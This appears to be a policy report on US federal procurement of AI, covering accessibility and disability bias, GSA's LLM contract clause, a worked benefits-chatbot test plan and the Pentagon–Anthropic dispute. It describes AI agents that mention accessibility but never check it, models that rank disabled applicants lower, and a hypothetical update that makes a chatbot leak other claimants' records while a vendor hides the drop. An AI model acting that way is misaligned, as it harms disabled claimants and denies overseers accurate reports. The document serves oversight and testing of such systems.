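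None of the 90 sites was fully accessible. They averaged 80 faulty elements each, and the true number is probably higher because scanners miss many defects. All 90 failed the contrast rule. Yet 80 of the sites got a perfect score for following the description, so an official who tried one of those 80 with a mouse would probably have approved it. The agent mentioned accessibility in nearly half of the runs with readable reasoning, but no agent ran an accessibility check.

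Huq and colleagues repeated 24 of the builds with accessibility instructions that the agents could load. General instructions raised the average accessibility score from 88.1 to 92.1. Instructions on contrast reduced the share of elements with contrast faults from 12.5 to 4.0 percent. But no site became fully accessible, and the general instructions lowered the average score for working features by 19 points. An agency that uses an AI tool to repair a form should therefore check that claimants can still submit it.

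Instructions may help more with simpler material. Amado-Salvatierra had one general-purpose model produce educational materials, first with an everyday request and then with detailed WCAG criteria in the prompt. Average compliance on his scoring sheet rose from 24.2 to 96.7 percent. This was only a pilot, with one item of each type per condition, all scored by one person. He also warns that some AI tools condense a source into infographics so dense that even sighted readers struggle, a problem a WCAG checklist wouldn't detect.

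Section 508 has rules for authoring tools, which are software people use to create content for others. Such a tool must offer a way to produce conforming content, but it doesn't have to do so by default. A vendor could point to results like Amado-Salvatierra's and argue that users only have to ask for conforming content, but Huq and colleagues' results suggest that asking isn't enough for a whole website. Google's report is inconsistent on whether these rules apply to Gemini. In three rows, Google writes that Gemini is "not an authoring tool", but in another it describes how Gemini prompts users "in its capacity as an authoring tool". The second description is more convincing, since Gemini can draft a document and export it to Google Docs.

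GSA's *Recommendations* encourage agencies to use AI to create, evaluate and repair content, and to train staff to configure and prompt it for those tasks. They also advise agencies to align their testing with GSA's shared baselines for web pages and documents, so that AI-generated content meets the standards before publication. This advice is sensible, but it relies on agencies to test their content, and they tested only a quarter of their documents in fiscal year 2025. If AI lets staff produce documents faster than testers can check them, that share will fall.

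### Whether the system serves disabled people as well as others

AI can greatly help people with disabilities. The Digital Accessibility Centre's *AI, Accessibility, and Trust* describes Siân, who would usually need about 45 minutes to make a simple table in Microsoft Word but can now make one with a single spoken instruction to ChatGPT. This works for her only because the software recognizes her speech.

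Speech recognition has often failed people whose speech is affected by conditions such as cerebral palsy or ALS. Green, MacDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*, tested recordings from 432 people with speech impairments. For half of them, standard systems got more than about 31 percent of words wrong. Adapting a model to each speaker reduced the median error rate to 4.6 percent. Standard systems have improved since then, but an agency should still test with people who have speech impairments before putting a voice system on its benefits line.

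Disabled people can also be at a disadvantage when AI compares or scores them. For *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) added disability-related honours, such as a scholarship and an award, to a researcher's CV and asked GPT-4 to rank the new version against the original. The new version had more achievements, yet GPT-4 ranked it first in only 15 of 60 trials. That rose to 37 when the researchers instructed GPT-4 to avoid bias against disabled people. The experiment used a single CV and an obsolete model, so the results are weak evidence about current products, but an agency could easily repeat it on any tool it is considering.

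Benefits systems can do more direct harm. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive, and many lost hours. Lecher (2018) reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people. The algorithm was a fairly simple formula, not an LLM. A person using a screen reader could have found the software accessible and still lost care because of the error.

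A subtler problem is software that treats mentions of disability as offensive. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) found that a program for detecting abusive comments rated "I am a deaf person" as much more toxic than "I am a tall person". A similar filter on the benefits agency's chatbot might block claimants for describing their own disabilities.

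The Section 508 standards barely address these failures. They require at least one way to use a product without speech, so a telephone service that accepts only spoken answers would fail. A service that also accepts key presses can pass, however badly it recognises a claimant's voice. No criterion covers how a system ranks applicants, calculates care or describes disability. Microsoft's *Accessibility and inclusion for agent design* warns designers that AI can produce bias or discrimination against people with disabilities, but a standard ACR has no row where a vendor could report either.

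Other laws and rules partly fill the gap. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act forbids disability discrimination in federal agencies' programs, and OMB's rules require testing of high-impact AI, but neither sets a passing threshold for testers to apply. Claimants could argue that a chatbot that misunderstands them denies the "comparable" access that the Section 508 statute requires, but the technical standards wouldn't help them prove it.

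### The Access Board and the EU AI Act

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI encouraged the Access Board to consult the public and give advice on AI and disability. The Board held public hearings in 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Board has not added AI requirements to the Section 508 standards, which it last revised in 2017. GSA plans to "engage on emerging technologies" so that policies and guidance reflect accessibility, but gives no date and proposes no new rule.

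The European Union's AI Act covers both accessibility and safety. Article 16 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to meet the EU's existing accessibility requirements for public-sector websites and for products and services. Providers must also manage the system's risks, examine its training data for possible bias, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. High-risk uses include recruitment and deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits, so a company that sells a tool for deciding benefits claims in Europe must meet both the accessibility and the safety requirements.

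Even under the EU AI Act, the accessibility requirements mainly cover whether people can perceive and operate a product. The duties on data and performance cover unequal accuracy. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and benefits.

### An acceptance check for a benefits chatbot

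The benefits agency could test all three parts of its chatbot before release. The sample sizes and limits below are invented.

| Test | Tester | Result that blocks release | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question, read the reply, attach a document and reach a member of staff | Certified Trusted Tester, using only a keyboard and then two screen readers | Any task the tester can't finish | Section 508 |
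| Wait for replies of different lengths | Same tester | The screen reader doesn't announce that a reply is ready | Contract, citing WCAG 2.1 |
| Check 299 replies and letters, including tables and Spanish text | Accessibility staff, by scan and then by hand | One failure that hides information from a reader | Section 508, with a sample size set by contract |
| Ask 500 pairs of questions that differ only in whether the claimant mentions a disability | Benefits specialists who don't know which version they are marking | Correct answers differ by more than 2 percentage points, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Contract |
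| Use voice input, if the chatbot has it | 20 paid participants with atypical speech | No way to finish without speech, or a participant can't get help from a person | Section 508 for the first, contract for the second |
| Complete a whole enquiry | 12 paid participants with different disabilities | A barrier that stops a participant and that staff can reproduce | Contract |

If an AI model completes 299 test items with no serious failure, that result supports a failure rate below 1 percent. The agency should draw the items from past enquiries, because staff tend to make invented questions too tidy.

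For the paired questions, the right answer must be the same in both versions. "How long do I have to appeal?" works if the deadline is the same for everyone, but "Do I qualify?" may not, since a disability can change the answer. Suppose the chatbot answers both versions correctly in 440 pairs and both wrongly in 30. In 24 of the other 30 pairs, only the version without the disability is correct, and in six only the version with it is. The correct answers then number 464 and 446, a difference of

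(464 − 446) / 500 = 3.6 percentage points.

If mentioning a disability made no difference, each of those 30 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would happen in only about one in 700 tests. The agency should therefore block release and check the 24 pairs for a common cause, such as a filter that reacts to the names of medical conditions.

An official outside the office that wants the chatbot should decide whether to release it. If the chatbot fails a Section 508 test, the agency needs either a repair or a documented exception and another means of access. The contract tests apply even if the vendor's Accessibility Conformance Report (ACR) has no row for them.

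The agency should repeat the window tests when the interface changes, and repeat the tests of replies and paired questions when the vendor changes the model or its instructions. Marking the 1,000 paired answers takes 50 hours at three minutes an answer. The agency could mark the full set before launch and a smaller sample after minor updates, but the smaller sample would reveal only larger gaps.

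## Writing AI terms into the contract

The benefits agency can hold its chatbot vendor to a limit on wrong answers only if the limit is in the contract. The FAR has no standard clause for accessibility, but GSA has written one for large language models (LLMs). Clause 552.239-7001 took effect on 19 October 2026 after two public drafts. It gives agencies broad rights to test a model and to stop using it, but it doesn't set a minimum score.

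### The March draft

GSA released the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 6 March 2026 and planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its set of long-term contracts for commercial products. The draft covered every kind of AI. The government would own whatever its staff entered into a system and whatever the system produced, and vendors could not train models on either. Vendors could use only American AI. The company that signed the contract would also be responsible for the model's developer, even if the developer was not a party to the contract.

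Under the most contested sentence, a vendor's system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's or developer's discretionary policies. The vendor also had to license the system for "any lawful Government purpose". An LLM may refuse a request because its developer trained it to, or because a separate filter or a standing instruction blocks the request. GSA added that vendors need not retrain a model or alter its weights, so the ban seems to have targeted filters and instructions. It was unclear what vendors should do about refusals learned in training.

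The ban also fit poorly with another part of the draft, which gave vendors seven days to report any change that materially weakened a system's safeguards. A vendor that switched off a filter to comply with the ban might then have had to report the change as a weakened safeguard.

Vendors had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two unbiased AI principles that OMB applies to federal LLM purchases. The government could test a system at any time with benchmarks it did not have to disclose, and could suspend use until the vendor fixed any problems. If an agency ended a contract because the vendor had broken the principles, the vendor would owe reasonable decommissioning costs, with no upper limit.

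After industry objected strongly, GSA left the clause out of that month's update to the schedule contracts and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

### The June revision

GSA published a second draft of its AI contract clause on 17 June in the Federal Register (2026) and took comments until 3 August. This version applied only to LLMs that process government data. It no longer banned AI systems from refusing requests because of vendor policy, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

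Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes other concessions. GSA retreated from the "any lawful Government purpose" licence and replaced the ban on foreign AI with a preference for American systems. It also capped decommissioning costs and required agencies to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause.

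The June draft was stricter in other respects. It dropped the words "commercial efforts" (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026), so vendors would have had to meet the unbiased AI principles rather than just try to. It also required vendors to report any known failure to follow the clause within 72 hours (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026).

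### What the final clause requires

GSA announced the final version of the clause on 28 September, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. The clause is in memorandum RGO-2026-01, which collects GSA's authorised departures from its own purchasing regulation. Under *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), contracting officers may use the new text early, must use it in solicitations issued from its effective date, and may add it to existing contracts. The text stays in force until GSA rescinds it or makes it a formal regulation.

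GSA planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts on 6 November, in an update called Refresh 34. Formal rulemaking was to follow in late November, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026).

The final text of GSA's clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent, a document tool with an LLM or something similar, if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that, under its own terms, the clause does not apply if the vendor uses the LLM only internally. Because the clause names document tools, it can cover AI features in office software that OMB's purchasing rules exclude.

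The vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM to answer factual questions, prioritizing accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. This rule mostly governs the vendor's conduct, so a vendor that made those efforts and still delivered an unreliable model might not have broken it.

The government may run automated assessments of the LLM for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It can test the product in the form its staff use, including the vendor's filters and instructions. The vendor must make best efforts to supply the tools for this testing.

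Vendors have seven calendar days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safeguards or reduces performance or truthfulness. They have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. The government can suspend use of the LLM at any time. If it terminates an order for cause, the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25 percent of that order's value.

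For AI agents, the vendor must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, such as which sources it searched. According to Zava, the clause includes a warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". When the contract ends, the vendor must delete government data, including copies and any model weights it fine-tuned for the agency, and document the deletion.

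### What suppliers and civil-society groups objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on its revised AI clause over the summer. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the unbiased AI principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked for clearer bias terms and a defined period for fixing problems.

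GSA removed most of the language on the principles, including the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the changes and told FedScoop that they reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). GSA could not drop the requirement entirely, because an executive order still requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow the principles. On request, vendors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles, although the clause no longer lists them.

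The right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" also survived, though nobody has defined the phrase. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that officials could label content they disliked as ideological and refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that even the terms "accuracy" and "objectivity" gave officials some room to pressure vendors, though much less than the earlier drafts had. These concerns seem justified, because an agency that dislikes a model's answers on climate change, for example, could suspend the model without showing that any of the answers were wrong.

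Vendors need not pass GSA's requirements on foreign control down to the suppliers of fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. The exception doesn't cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training data and code. The distinction makes some sense because outsiders can inspect the data behind a fully open model. But few developers of powerful models publish their training data, so the exception may rarely apply to the models agencies most want.

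In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that it was unclear when an LLM "processed" government data, and worried that officials would insert the clause as a precaution. The final definition of what the clause covers and the provision that removes it where it isn't needed should both help. Nvidia had argued that obligations should fall on whoever handles the data rather than whoever made the model. GSA now applies the clause only to subcontractors that handle government data.

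Suppliers did less well on testing. The Business Software Alliance (2026) wanted agencies to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed government standards. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the June draft allowed undisclosed benchmarks. Another firm, PilieroMazza, noted that the draft also required the government to tell vendors enough to fix the problems it found. The final version still lets the government use its own benchmarks. It also broadens the government's power to suspend, which under the June draft lasted only until the vendor resolved the performance issues.

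The final clause does not include the ban on refusals. Civil-society groups had good reason to oppose the ban, because a vendor's usage policy may be the only thing that stops an official from using a model in a harmful but legal way. The clause still overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict, so a vendor that wants to rule out a use such as tracking protesters would be wise to negotiate that limit into the order instead of relying on terms that users accept with a click.

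### Compared with Section 508

| | Section 508 | GSA's LLM clause |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | 38 WCAG criteria, plus rules for hardware and software | General aims such as accuracy and objectivity, with no pass marks |
| Standard report | The VPAT, which most vendors use | Documents on request, with no common form |
| Test method | Trusted Tester and shared baselines | The government's own automated benchmarks |
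| Exceptions | Three, each with written reasons and another means of access | No similar waiver, though vendors may finish some missing oversight features after award |
| Public results | A yearly assessment of agencies, with little on individual products | Apparently no duty to publish |

GSA's LLM clause includes accountability terms that many accessibility contracts lack, including a right to test the live product, a deadline for reporting harmful changes and a power to suspend. But it doesn't have detailed criteria like those of Section 508, so a vendor can't tell from the clause what score its model needs.

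Agencies could keep their test questions secret and still publish what they measure and the score they require. For instance, the benefits agency could announce that its chatbot must refuse at least 97 percent of requests for another person's records.

### A model update that weakens refusals

Suppose the agency's chatbot runs on a model that the vendor licenses from a developer. The agency has a private set of 300 requests that the chatbot should refuse, such as attempts to obtain another claimant's medical file. At launch, the chatbot answered six of them, or 2 percent. The figures and dates in this example are invented.

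On 2 March the developer updates the model to make it refuse fewer harmless questions. The vendor runs its own tests on 10 March and finds that the chatbot now reveals information it should protect. The vendor has until 17 March to notify the agency. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any harmful effects found.

The seven days start when the vendor identifies the problem, so the agency may not hear of it until 15 days after the update. If the chatbot gets 20 improper requests a day, it will have received 300 by then. A vendor that never tests its updates might find no problems to report. The agency should require the vendor to test the chatbot after every update, and should also run its own tests.

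An agency may get a longer warning if the developer replaces one model with another. The vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use both models side by side for at least 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 days before a minor one. If an outside developer controls the change, the vendor must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide early access. By Zava's count, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, so an agency whose vendor took the full five business days would have had 54 days left. A developer that changes a model's behaviour without changing its name may give no warning.

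After receiving the notice, the agency runs its 300 requests against the live chatbot, which answers 33 of them, or 11 percent. The agency suspends the chatbot the same day, without having to prove a breach, and sends claimants to the telephone line. The vendor restores the earlier model or adds a filter, and the agency repeats the test before reopening the service.

Getting compensation would be harder. The clause requires the vendor to report weakened safeguards, but it doesn't set a minimum refusal rate. A vendor that sent its notice on time may have done everything the clause requires. The agency would have a much stronger case if its order had limited wrong answers to 3 percent of the 300 requests, because an 11 percent failure rate would then break the contract.

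Suppose the order did include that limit, the vendor can't fix the chatbot, and the agency terminates the order for cause. If the order was worth $400,000, the vendor's liability for decommissioning is capped at 25 percent of that, or $100,000. If removing the chatbot costs $180,000, the agency pays the remaining $80,000. The cap makes federal work less risky for small vendors, but it also reduces what vendors pay when they break their promises.

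A vendor that discovered the drop on 10 March and stayed silent would miss the seven-day deadline on 17 March. Missing it is probably a material violation, which the vendor must report within another 72 hours. A vendor already hiding the drop may not report the missed deadline either, so the agency would probably have to discover both through its own tests.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

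In that example the agency and the vendor both want the chatbot to refuse, but in early 2026 the Defense Department objected to a supplier's safeguards. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded that the company allow use for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. After the talks failed, the president ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that threaten national security.

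Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a public statement that February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance with AI endangered basic liberties. Pentagon officials replied that they wanted neither, but that a company shouldn't dictate how the military operates within the law. In court, the government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

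The courts have so far reached different results under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the government's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

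The security argument has some force, because a commander can't rely on software that its supplier might restrict during an operation. But the benefits agency depends on its vendor having similar control when it asks the vendor to restore a weakened safeguard. A contract could reduce the military's risk by fixing the model version, requiring that it run on government computers and requiring approval for changes. If those terms weren't enough, the department could have bought a different model.

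The designation went further than a refusal to buy, because it threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors. Under Section 508, an agency uses its buying power to get a product with better protections for users, and the vendor usually risks only a lost sale. Here the government used its buying power against a company that would not remove restrictions on use. As a result, some other developers may now offer agencies fewer restrictions than they think wise.

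Government policy toward Anthropic has been inconsistent, however. A month after the appeals ruling, GSA expanded its purchasing agreement with the company, giving agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

### Should governments regulate AI by contract?

*Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (Coglianese and Lampmann, 2021) argues for writing AI terms into government contracts. Agencies can do this without waiting for legislation, and can adapt the terms to each use. Vendors may then extend the better practices to their private customers.

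GSA's clause supports the point about speed, since it took 227 days to go from first draft to effective date, while the Access Board took a decade to replace its accessibility standards. Public comment also improved the clause, as GSA dropped the refusal ban and the unlimited liability within four months. The argument about private customers is less certain, because a developer could keep separate terms for the government, and federal sales are probably a small share of the largest developers' revenue.

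One objection is that contracts hide policy decisions. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that when agencies buy machine-learning systems as if they were ordinary products, vendors make choices that belong to the government, with little public involvement. One such choice is how many wrong refusals the benefits agency should tolerate in exchange for better privacy. If the agency leaves that balance to the developer's next update, nobody accountable to claimants has made the decision.

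Sanchez-Graells (2024), writing about Britain in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that public buyers have the skills to regulate AI through their contracts, and expects them to rely on the industry's own standards. That is a serious problem for GSA's clause, which leaves each agency to choose benchmarks, run them and decide when to suspend a product. Agencies already struggle to check accessibility, even though someone else has written the criteria and the test method.

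Contract terms are also easier to change than law. GSA can rescind its clause without asking Congress, and a future administration could bring back the refusal ban or remove the duty to report weakened safeguards. Congress would have to amend Section 508 to end an agency's duty to buy accessible technology.

The people an AI system affects are not parties to these contracts. A blind claimant who can't use an agency's chatbot can complain under Section 508 and then sue the agency. If the chatbot gave her medical file to a stranger, she might have a claim under privacy law, but GSA's clause probably wouldn't let her enforce the vendor's promises. Only the agency could enforce them, and it might decide not to in order to keep the chatbot running.
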